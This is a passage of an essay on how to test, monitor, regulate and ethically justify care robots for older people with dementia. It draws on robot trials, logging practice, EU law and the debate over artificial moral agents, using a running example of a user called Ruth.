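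In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares and used software to check every possible run. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person did not fall. They couldn't prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person. For each run, testers should therefore record both whether the robot chose the best available action and whether the person came to harm. If the robot often chooses well and people still get hurt, it may need different abilities, or the home may need a human carer.

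A 10-second forecast can help a robot prevent collisions, but it is too short to help prevent loneliness. At the speed of the e-puck simulation, looking one day ahead would take 144 seconds for each action, and the forecast would also need a model of Ruth. Before release, a developer has more time and can simulate years of care with many invented users. These simulations could show that a robot would override 1,040 refusals a year, but not whether Ruth would then give up refusing, because a simulated user gives up only if someone has programmed her to. If a small change in such an assumption turns a good result into a serious harm, the developer should stop and collect evidence about real people.

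### Supervised trials and limited release

A supervised trial, with someone there to stop the robot, can show whether a user mistakes a question for an order or thinks the robot is sulking when it pauses. The participants should include people as impaired as the eventual users will become, with proper safeguards and their assent at each session. The team should end a session if someone is distressed. It should end the whole trial if participants can't stop the robot themselves, or obey it because they fear losing its help.

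Researchers should count every time a helper steps in, since the robot might have failed without that help. It also matters how much of the robot's work people do. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial with 73 lonely older people in and around Tokyo. Human operators spoke with them through a small robot, so even an excellent result would be weak evidence for a robot that talks by itself.

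After supervised trials, the developer can release the robot to a few homes. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning behind this approach for aircraft. Nobody can test an aircraft enough before certification to predict how it will perform over its whole working life. Regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that formulates this "confidence bootstrapping" mathematically for self-driving cars.

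A trial without failures gives less assurance about care robots than about aircraft. Suppose 20 homes use the robot for six months without a failure. By the rule of three, there could still be three failures in those homes over another six months, or 15 if 100 homes used the robot for six months. The aircraft argument supports a stronger conclusion because it also relies on the probability that the software has no faults, which engineers estimate from how they built and checked it. This probability is harder to estimate for a care robot when people disagree about what counts as a fault. A limited release is therefore acceptable only if people can notice and correct the likely failures.

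The release can still reveal effects that the earlier stages miss, particularly if the developer delays the robot in a randomly chosen half of the homes. The Tokyo trial had a delayed group of this kind, according to *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*. If family visits fall in the homes with robots but not in the homes still waiting for one, the robot is a likely cause. The developer should agree in advance what would stop the release, such as a single recording made in a private room or a fall in visits beyond a set limit. Someone outside the company should decide whether that has happened.

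### What trials of care robots have found

One of the largest randomised trials tested PARO, a robot that looks and sounds like a baby seal. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned each facility to PARO, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.

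Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than they did the switched-off one. Compared with usual care, the working robot also brought slightly more pleasure and, on video, slightly less agitation. But the three groups did not differ when staff rated agitation with a standard questionnaire. The working robot was no better than the switched-off one for mood or agitation, and residents did not use it significantly more to engage with other people, so a care home with little money might reasonably buy a toy instead.

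Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 reports of randomised trials with adults and children. Because some reports shared participants, the 34 cover about 27 separate groups. The table shows the pooled results that matter most for older people. An effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If an interval includes zero, there may be no benefit.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
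|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and apathy | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Agitation | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Quality of life | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |

The one significant result came from six trials, and it stopped being significant when Kim and Jeon left out any one of five of them. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine clinical use and that robots should supplement human care. Only two of the 34 reports came from homes or the community, where Ruth lives. The review also didn't pool results on loneliness or on how often family visited, although these are two of the main hopes and fears about care robots.

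Other studies of loneliness give mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group compared with the control group. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, users of the Korean doll were less lonely and depressed after about six months, but 14 users whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms showed no significant change. Nagata and colleagues cite another study of the doll in which depression improved after three months but not after six. People may have got used to the doll.

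Nagata and colleagues' own study is one of the longest. Five Japanese women aged 85 to 90, who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, kept a small talking robot called RoBoHoN for 18 months. The table shows their scores on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, where higher means lonelier.

| Participant | Before | After 4 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 43 | 48 |
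| 2 | 39 | 44 | 35 |
| 3 | 45 | 29 | 33 |
| 4 | 47 | 42 | 45 |
| 5 | 34 | 22 | 26 |

Most of the early gains didn't last, as the team says, but all five women still scored lower at 18 months than before the robot came. Depression scores rose for three of them. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this the robot caused. The fifth woman, for example, also had more family visits and went to day care more often. She was the only one who didn't want to keep the robot, because it repeated itself.

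The women's behaviour may be more informative than their scores. One made the robot a cushion, although she sometimes felt it was watching her. Another heard the robot mention the heat and left something nearby to cool it. A woman with delusions sometimes blamed an imaginary animal, which she believed was persecuting her, when the robot stopped talking. A ten-minute demonstration with healthy volunteers would probably not have revealed any of this.

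Even 18 months is less than a third of Ruth's five years, and ten weeks is about 4% of them. Residents in the PARO group had 26 sessions on average, or about six and a half hours with the robot. Longer trials are difficult in care homes because participants are old and ill. Seven of the 138 people in that group had died by week 15. Funding also runs out. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 research projects, most of which lasted three or four years, including the time needed to build the robot. Nobody has therefore tested whether a care robot is good for someone over the whole course of dementia, so developers have to keep looking for harm after they sell the robot.

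### Logs, reviews and signs of slow harm

A useful log entry records what the robot detected, what it did, which rule or model output led to the action, the software version, and what the person said or did next. The robot should also log decisions not to act. The log is a form of surveillance, so it shouldn't store sound or pictures without the person's consent.

Nobody will read all 1,500 decisions a month. If a nurse reads 30 at random, she has a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects one decision in ten, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects one in a hundred. So she should also read every emergency, every override and a selection of refusals. Logs can also be lost. Nagata and colleagues lost access to theirs when they replaced a customised robot with the commercial model, partly for privacy reasons, so they had no record of conversations for more than half of the study.

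Someone should also review the arrangement with Ruth, perhaps after one month and then every three months. An extra review should follow a hospital stay, a bereavement or a major update. As with washing, someone who knows her should ask the questions while the robot is out of the room. The reviewer can also watch how she behaves when it comes back. Emmer De Albuquerque Green points out that care workers and families are the ones who will witness any harm, so they need training in what to look for. Warning signs include:

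- She rings friends less often, or cuts visits short to get back to the robot.
- She has stopped refusing its suggestions, or asks its permission.
- She no longer does things she could still do when it arrived.
- She whispers, covers the robot or avoids a room.
- She worries about its feelings or goes without something for its sake.

Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, Ruth may refuse less often because the robot has learned when to ask. Where possible, the reviewer should try changing the robot's behavior. If her calls recover once it no longer starts conversations in the evening, the family has evidence that those conversations were contributing to the drop.

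Software can help decide whom to check, but it shouldn't make the diagnosis. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a program that looks for depression in how people use the Hyodol robot. It missed few people at risk but raised many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 users are depressed, and a program flags 9 of them along with 45 of the others. Only one in six of the people flagged is depressed. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, but not if it leads to a note in someone's medical record.

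### Updates and withdrawal

According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, the maker of ElliQ updates its software every three to four weeks. At that rate, a robot would go through at least 65 versions in five years. Ruth's robot makes 1,050 decisions in three weeks, so even if it never failed in that time, we could conclude only that the current version fails less than once in 350 decisions.

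Evidence gathered before an update can still count if there is good reason to believe the update made nothing worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions statistical work that uses this assumption for self-driving cars. The assumption is reasonable for a corrected spelling mistake, but much less so for a new language model, which could be better on average but worse with people who mumble. The developer should rerun the scenario tests, compare the old and new answers, try the update in a few homes and keep a way to restore the old version. Security fixes may need to go out faster.

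Small changes can matter to the user. When Nagata and colleagues replaced one woman's robot with an identical-looking one, the count of days since she and the robot first met restarted, which confused her. Ruth's robot should keep the same voice and settings where possible, and someone should tell her about any change she is likely to notice.

A person can also lose their robot permanently. RoBoHoN's speech processing relied on its maker's servers, and a robot of this kind would probably stop responding to speech correctly if the company closed. Nagata and colleagues recommend planning for replacement and removal in any long-term use. Before Ruth signs anything, the supplier should tell her how much notice it would give before ending the service, which functions work without the internet, who would take over her reminders and what would happen to her data. It could also pay another organisation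 to hold the software and keep essential functions running.

The family could try two weeks without the robot in the first year. If Ruth is miserable or can't manage her medication, they will find out while she can still discuss it and learn another method. By the fifth year, suddenly removing the robot might feel to her like a death or a theft, so a person should visit more often before and after it goes.

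### Duties before sale

No EU law deals specifically with care robots, so makers have to comply with several broader ones. Since February 2025, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has banned systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in significantly harmful ways. From August 2026, makers must also ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, which it may be to Miriam but not to her mother.

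The Act, as adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in a product that needs an outside safety assessment, and AI that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, enable logging and human oversight, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for emotion recognition and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so developers should check the dates in the Act's current text.

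The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires makers to consider psychological stress as well as dangerous contact when people and machines share a space. Makers must enable a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, they must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. A year of data helps an investigator after a collision, but it would not be enough to trace a harm that began in Ruth's second year and became visible in her fifth. Medical device law also applies if the maker intends the robot to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease.

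Technical standards add detail but are generally voluntary. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers the physical safety of personal care robots, including those that carry people or support their movement. BS 8611, published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a British guide to identifying ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy. IEC 63310, published in 2025, sets performance criteria for robots that help people live at home. A robot could meet all three standards and still tell Miriam about a tablet that her mother wanted to keep private.

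### Remedies after harm

In the EU, people harmed by a product can claim compensation mainly under the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, because the rules that apply before sale don't provide any. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product and can make manufacturers liable for faulty updates, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

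If a defect made a robot spill boiling tea on Ruth, she would have a fairly clear claim. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so she might have a claim if she became clinically depressed, but it would be hard to prove that the robot caused it. Humiliation in front of friends, lost visits and a breach of privacy don't by themselves count as damage. She could seek compensation for misuse of her data under data protection law, and perhaps sue a care agency for negligence. If she lives in England, the new directive doesn't apply to her claim, and she would rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which predates talking robots that change every month.

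Proof will often depend on records the company holds. The directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against an importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain. If every liable company has gone bankrupt, member states may pay compensation from a public scheme, but they don't have to set one up.

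## Whether a robot's ethical conduct can be justified

A court can decide who is liable when a care robot spills tea without deciding whether the robot should have been allowed to carry it. People who want a moral justification for a care robot may be asking whether a robot can act rightly, whether its conduct can rest on a defensible moral theory, or whether it is right to build the robot at all.

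The answers can differ. Suppose that in the second year Ruth refuses her tablets because they upset her stomach. The robot puts the box away and asks whether it may tell the nurse about her stomach. A good carer would probably do the same, so the robot has acted rightly. But if it picked that response at random, nobody could defend the way it chose. And if a care agency bought the robot in order to cancel the nurse's visits, the purchase may have been wrong however well the robot behaves.

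### The case against artificial moral agents

Much of the literature on whether to build such robots responds to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about more than safety, without real-time human input, which is close to Moor's explicit moral agent. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building one and find them all inadequate, though they don't try to prove that building one is always wrong. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

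Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered them separately in a joint paper, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). All eight think the research is worthwhile, but they often disagree about why. In a later reply, *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that some machines should become moral agents but most should not.

One argument for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots will work in places where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog to reason ethically. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of the eight, replies that Corti only advises. When a machine takes over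 the whole of a task that requires moral judgment from a person, the designers must either build in a substitute for that judgment or do without it. Ruth's robot resembles Corti when the nurse reads its log, but not at midnight, when nobody answers the phone and the robot is left to decide what to do.

The most important reason for giving care robots morals is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, yet nobody proposes giving either machine morals. If the aim is to prevent harm, developers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" also encourages users to believe it cares about them.

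Two of the eight partly agree. Adam Poulsen wants safe design to come first, with the robot making moral choices only within the limits that design sets. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but takes them back if she is about to hit something. Alejandro Rosas thinks safe design is enough for most of today's care robots. Programmers can translate their principles into rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*", and the robot needs only the rules, just as a cash machine pays out the right amount without any concept of honesty.

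Fossa's counterexample is a patient who is very weak but of sound mind and decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her, which is safe but wrong. Formosa and Ryan list three situations in which safety is not enough: when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, as when someone refuses medicine. Even then, they think a robot needs moral judgment only if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

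Fossa shows that a safe robot can act wrongly, but not that it has to reason morally to avoid this. A programmer could add the rule "stop feeding her if she refuses", which is the kind of rule Rosas has in mind. ALMI, the cooking robot, already works this way, checking for assent without any concept of autonomy. Such rules could cover most of what happens with Ruth's tablets, but they are much less adequate for a robot that runs on a language model and has to respond to anything she might say.

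Another argument is that complex robots will behave unpredictably and so need moral constraints. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. Nobody can predict the Go program AlphaGo's next move, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Formosa and Ryan object that nobody can confine a care robot this way. They discuss Robbins's later idea of "envelopment", which means enclosing a task so that nothing unexpected can get in, as a dishwasher does with dirty plates. Envelopment could help with part of Ruth's care, since a locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time would prevent a double dose whatever the robot did. It would not work for a conversation about why she doesn't want the tablet, because nobody can keep the unexpected out of a conversation.

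Few people firmly defend the argument that moral robots would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish trust from reliance, because we can be betrayed by a person but only disappointed by a kettle. Winfield also doubts that ethical behaviour would increase trust. He thinks explanations matter more, and that an older person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. Formosa and Ryan add that a moral robot might be less trustworthy if it deceived people for their own good.

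Some machine ethicists hope that a moral robot could refuse to let people misuse it. The critics van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what such a robot should do if an older person wants a fourth glass of wine. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson say it should refuse and contact the person's doctor if she had left instructions about heavy drinking. Erica Neely thinks the robot should probably refuse if the person accepted it to look after their health, but should fetch the wine if it is only there to help with physical tasks. Formosa and Ryan say a relative would usually fetch the wine. The Andersons, Neely, and Formosa and Ryan all defend moral machines, and their disagreement supports the critics' point that it often isn't clear what counts as misuse.

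The claim that robots could reason better than people, because they are impartial and never tired, is also open to doubt. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" assumes a known moral standard, that good judgment may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Rosas answers that we can rely on human rights without first finding absolute moral truths. Poulsen compares the worry about lost skills to Socrates' warning that writing would weaken memory. Winfield agrees with the critics on this point because his own experiments convinced him that robots don't resolve dilemmas better than people.

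The last argument is that building moral machines teaches us about morality. Critics reply that people don't reason by ethical theories, so programming a theory reveals little about human morality. But Formosa and Ryan point out that the Andersons' program MedEthEx found a principle that was implicit in ethicists' judgments and that, according to the Andersons, nobody had stated before. This is a good reason to research moral machines, though it doesn't justify putting one in someone's home.

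In 2019, Winfield called the moratorium premature because explicit moral agents existed only as laboratory prototypes. A moratorium would be harder to apply now, because a doll that talks through ChatGPT can discuss right and wrong even though nobody sells it as a moral reasoner. A ban on advertising moral reasoning wouldn't affect the doll, but a ban on the ability itself would cover most robots that can hold a conversation.

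### Reasonable disagreement

If people can't agree on a moral theory, it isn't obvious which one a robot should follow. John Rawls argued that people can disagree in this way without being ignorant or selfish. He called the causes of such disagreement the burdens of judgment, which include complex evidence, vague moral concepts such as dignity, and differences in people's lives that lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. Miriam and the nurse could know all the facts about Ruth's tablets and still disagree about when to worry.

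Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a great deal and still have to act where they disagree. Neely adds that nobody expects humans to settle ethics before they make decisions.

The comparison with human decisions leaves out scale. A nurse who takes a controversial view of refusals affects her own patients, and her colleagues can argue with her. A company that programs the same view into 10,000 robots imposes it on 10,000 people, most of whom will never know that anyone made a choice. Rawls was concerned with how a state may use its power over citizens who reasonably disagree, and a large supplier of care robots has a little of that kind of power. Disagreement is therefore a reason for the company to keep its built-in rules few and easy to defend and to let Ruth decide the rest, though it can still build in some rules.

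### Judgment without principles

Some philosophers doubt that any set of principles can capture good moral judgment. Jonathan Dancy's particularism holds that a feature that favours an action in one case may count against it in another. If Ruth tells the robot to go away, that is normally a reason for it to leave, but if she says it because low blood sugar has confused her, it is a reason to call someone.

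*Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) argues that utilitarian calculation still requires judgment, because someone must decide whether to maximise happiness, pleasure or satisfied preferences, and how far ahead to look. Someone must also decide beforehand whether the robot should save the patient first if a fire breaks out while guests are visiting.

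One reply is that a robot can learn judgment without being given principles. Formosa and Ryan note that programs became expert at Go although people struggle to write down how experts play. But a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a program has no comparable measure of whether it treated Ruth well. A language model can respond to context with some subtlety, but its developers can't inspect its judgment in advance the way they can inspect a rule.

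A more modest reply is that a care robot doesn't need a complete morality, because it could follow sensible defaults and pass unusual cases to a person. This works when the robot can tell that a case is unusual, which can itself take judgment. A robot that mistakes Ruth's confusion for a firm refusal won't call for help. Particularism is therefore most worrying as a doubt about whether the robot will notice what matters. More rules won't help much with this, but better sensors and regular human checks might.

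### Acting for the right reasons

Kant argued that a shopkeeper who gives honest change only because honesty is good for business does the right thing, but that his action has no moral worth. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related objection to autonomous weapons in 2015, arguing that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. If they are right, Ruth's robot doesn't respect her when it puts away the pill box, because it can't respect anyone.

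Winfield accepts that an act is ethical because of the intention behind it and that robots have no intentions. But he replies that their designers do, and that a moral robot carries out those good intentions. This is only partly convincing, because the designers meant well towards users in general but did not know of Ruth, and the company may mainly have wanted to avoid lawsuits.

Reasons matter partly because they affect reliability. The shopkeeper might cheat if cheating were profitable. A robot can be reliable in this respect. Formosa and Ryan cite Moor's view that an explicit agent acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", because a moral consideration in its program produces the behaviour. A robot programmed to give weight to refusals will do so whether or not anyone is watching.

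Reasons also matter because of what they mean to the other person, and the objection succeeds on this point. Andtfolk and Estman argue that ethical freedom, the ability to judge what is good for someone out of concern for her, cannot pass to a machine. Ruth may be glad that the robot stopped when she said no, but she can't take it as a sign that the robot thinks she matters. The robot therefore deserves no moral credit, but its lack of concern doesn't make stopping wrong, just as it isn't wrong for a smoke alarm to wake a family without caring about them.

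### Someone to blame

Formosa and Ryan distinguish three worries about responsibility. People may blame the robot when they should blame its makers or owners. Perhaps nobody is fully responsible, because the robot made a choice that no person made. Even if the robot were responsible, it isn't clear how anyone could punish it.

They treat these as practical problems that regulation or convention can solve. A dog's owner is responsible for what it does without controlling its every move, and the law could treat the makers or owners of robots similarly. They accept that this may leave a "retribution gap", John Danaher's term for cases where people want someone punished but no individual deserves it. The Andersons see the robot's lack of responsibility as an advantage, because they want the blame to fall on designers and builders.

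Liability law can determine who pays, but Ruth's family may also want someone to explain what happened and admit a mistake. Suppose nobody hears about a month of missed tablets, as could happen with EthEl. The nurse's entry was accurate for a single dose, an engineer had made the clock restart every day, and Miriam had turned off the reports at her mother's request. Each decision was reasonable, so everyone can blame someone else. The same thing happens in hospitals without robots, but software makes it easier because the people involved may never meet.

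The best answer is to make a named person responsible for each decision before the robot starts making it. That person should understand the rule behind the decision, be able to change it and be told about its results. A nurse who can't change the rule would only be a convenient person to blame. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for a rule on these terms, the robot shouldn't use it.

### Whether robots can give people what they need

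*In the hands of machines?* (2006), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, argues that even a robot that always acted rightly might be a poor thing to give an older person. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, so the Sparrows expect managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the engineers intend. For many residents, the people who wash them or clean their rooms are their only regular company, so a cleaning robot could take away a resident's main conversation of the day.

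They also argue that robots can't give recognition. When a woman tells a cleaner where to put her photographs and the cleaner does it, another person has treated her wishes as important. If a robot put them there instead, nobody would have taken her wishes seriously.

Sparrow and Sparrow's most controversial claim is that robot companionship is unethical because it depends on deception. They argue that people who feel loved by a robot are mistaken, and that most of us want to be loved, not merely to believe that we are. They compare this with Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people the experience of a wonderful life. Most people would refuse to live in it because they want their lives to actually go well.

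Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, extends the argument to robots that work perfectly. He imagines a windowless nursing home where machines wash, feed and entertain the residents, who laugh and seem happy but have had no outside visitor for five years. Sparrow thinks these residents are badly off because they lack recognition and respect, which are good for people whether or not they notice them. Recognition means that others acknowledge them as particular, valued members of a community, and respect means that their aims count equally with other people's.

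The later version of the argument has held up better than the first because it doesn't depend on robots being boring or clumsy. In 2006 the Sparrows wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but people have since lived with companion robots for 18 months.

One reply is that a robot can help without pretending to care. The Sparrows themselves allow robots that lift people or carry trays, provided nobody cuts staff or hours as a result, though they doubt managers will keep to this condition. In August 2026 Andtfolk and Estman reached a similar position from the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson's account of caring as a compassionate response to suffering. They think robots can't care in this sense but could monitor people, give information and do routine tasks, which might leave human carers more time. Respess and colleagues, however, want their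 robot to give emotional support, a role the Sparrows would keep robots out of.

The reply is most convincing where the robot replaces nobody. No one sits with Ruth at two in the morning, so a robot that talks to her then takes away no human company. She would lose company if Miriam stopped ringing in the evening because the robot was there. A buyer could act on the Sparrows' condition by writing the current number of staff hours or visits into the contract and treating any reduction as a breach.

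Whether a robot's displays of emotion deceive also depends on the user. Formosa and Ryan compare these displays to acting, which deceives nobody who knows it is a performance. Ruth knows this in the first year but may no longer know it by the fifth. The performance raises a further problem if it influences what she does. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* warns that makers give robots human features partly to increase trust and compliance, and that this may violate people's autonomy. If Ruth swallows a tablet to avoid hurting the robot's feelings, the robot has persuaded her through a false belief that it has feelings.

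*The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged-Care Settings* (Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans, 2019) objects that the Sparrows criticise experts for ignoring older people but then do much the same themselves. It draws on focus groups with 59 older adults in Flanders and a review of earlier studies. Older people in those studies feared a dehumanised society and worried about autonomy and privacy, but they also saw robots as a "necessary evil" given the state of aged care. They had similar fears to the Sparrows but reached a less strict conclusion.

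The criticism is a little unfair, because the Sparrows end by proposing that older people decide. They suggest a deliberative poll, in which a representative group questions experts on both sides, discusses the matter at length and then votes. The organisers should offer real alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person, rather than ask whether people would prefer a robot to nothing. The Sparrows predict that older people would reject most of the proposed uses of robots. They may be wrong, but the poll would be a fairer test than a satisfaction survey of people who already depend on the machine.

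### The ethics of care

While the Sparrows ask what a robot can't give, other writers start from what good care involves and ask how a robot could contribute to it. The legal scholar Gary Chan Kok Yew argues for this approach in *Trust in and ethical design of carebots* (2021). He claims that the ethics of care has three advantages. Its principles are concrete enough to guide design and sensitive to the setting. It fits with utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and principlism, the approach common in medicine that weighs autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. It is also closely connected with trust.

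Ruth's refusal to take her tablets shows the first advantage. A robot that considered only autonomy would check whether her refusal was valid. One guided by the ethics of care would also ask what was wrong, so it would find out about her stomach and help her to get a gentler tablet. It would then check whether the change had helped, because care isn't complete until the person has responded to it.

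The second advantage is less certain. Many care ethicists developed their view in opposition to general principles, which they thought too abstract for real relationships. If the ethics of care agrees with every major theory, it may have lost some of what made it distinctive. Pirni and colleagues look for a compromise by keeping the attention to particular relationships but adding two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, which should direct judgment without dictating the answer. The robot should give weight to Ruth's refusal because she runs her own life, and to her upset stomach because she depends on others to put it right. A designer can use the two principles to identify what the robot must consider, but not to decide what it should do when they conflict.

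A robot may also be unable to practise care as the ethics of care describes it. *Revaluing Care's Care Norms and Carebots* argues that care requires habits of reflection and improvisation as well as the right values, and that robots have these only to a very limited extent. It doesn't rule out more responsive robots, but says they would have to learn through continuous experience, as people do. For a developer, the theory is therefore more useful as a guide to the whole arrangement of robot, family and nurse than as a program for the robot alone.

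### What "robust" could mean

Developers who can't prove that one moral theory is correct might still hope that their robot's conduct is ethically robust. "Robust" could mean that several theories support the same action, that small changes in a case don't change the result without good reason, or that the people affected accept the conduct. Ruth's refusals are a useful test of each meaning.

The table applies four theories to her refusal to take her tablets in the second year, when she explains that they upset her stomach, and in the fifth, when she pushes the box away and can't say what the tablets are for. Philosophers could dispute any of the table's entries.

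| Theory | Second year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Accept today, and tell the nurse soon | Do whatever works best overall, perhaps even hiding the tablet |
| Kantian ethics | Accept, and tell the nurse only if Ruth agrees | Don't force or deceive her |
| Prima facie duties, using MedEthEx's rule | Accept, because she understands her choice | Accept if only a small benefit is at stake; try again if there is a risk of harm |
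| Ethics of care | Accept, and help her to sort out her stomach | Find out whether she is frightened, in pain or just tired of being asked |

In the second year, all four theories support accepting the refusal. They differ about telling the nurse without Ruth's permission, but the robot can largely avoid the problem by asking Ruth. This agreement strongly supports a simple rule, because someone who rejects one of the theories can still accept the rule on other grounds.

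In the fifth year, the theories mostly allow the robot to gently offer the tablet again later and to let the nurse know. They don't all support an absolute ban on hiding the tablet in food, since a utilitarian might allow hiding it if that did more good than harm. The developer could get unanimous support for the ban by leaving utilitarianism out of the table, but then the agreement would depend on who chose the theories. The ban needs a separate defence, such as Ruth's claim against being deceived and the danger of letting a machine judge when deception would help.

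Stability is easier to test. In the second year, the robot should respond the same way whether Ruth says "no", "not today" or "they turn my stomach", but differently if she is sweating and confused, as in the paired test scenarios. A robot that accepted every refusal would be perfectly stable but would leave her in danger at midnight. People must therefore first decide which changes should affect its response, and if particularists are right, they can never list them all.

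Any robot that acts on a threshold will also have a point where a small change in its input makes a large difference to what it does. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for failing to call when Ruth's blood sugar is dangerously low, and 5 points for calling unnecessarily. If *p* is the probability that it is low, calling is better when 100*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above about 4.8%. If a new sensor reading raises the estimate from 4% to 6%, the robot goes from doing nothing to calling for help. A developer can make this change less abrupt by adding an intermediate step, such as asking Ruth a simple question or offering to check her blood sugar. The stability of the robot's behavior therefore depends on the actions available to it as well as on its moral rules.

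Seeking people's acceptance of a rule is the best response to reasonable disagreement, because they can accept the same rule for different reasons without agreeing about utilitarianism. In the second year, Ruth can accept or reject a rule that, when she refuses, the robot puts the box away and mentions her stomach to the nurse. The nurse can say whether the rule is medically safe, and Miriam can say whether she is willing to take the calls.

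But people sometimes accept things that are bad for them. Sparrow shares Nussbaum's caution about contentment, and Ruth might accept a bossy robot because she no longer expects anything better. Someone who approves of care robots in general also may not have accepted one for herself. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues report that older people tend to picture the users as someone else, lonelier or more confused than they are, partly to ease their own ethical concerns.

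By the fifth year, Ruth can no longer assess the rule, although what she said about it earlier still counts. She can still respond to how it affects her each morning. If she takes the tablet calmly when the robot brings the box back after breakfast, that is some evidence for the rule. If she starts to dread the sound of the robot's wheels, someone should change the rule, even if she approved it when she was well and Miriam and the nurse still think it is sensible.
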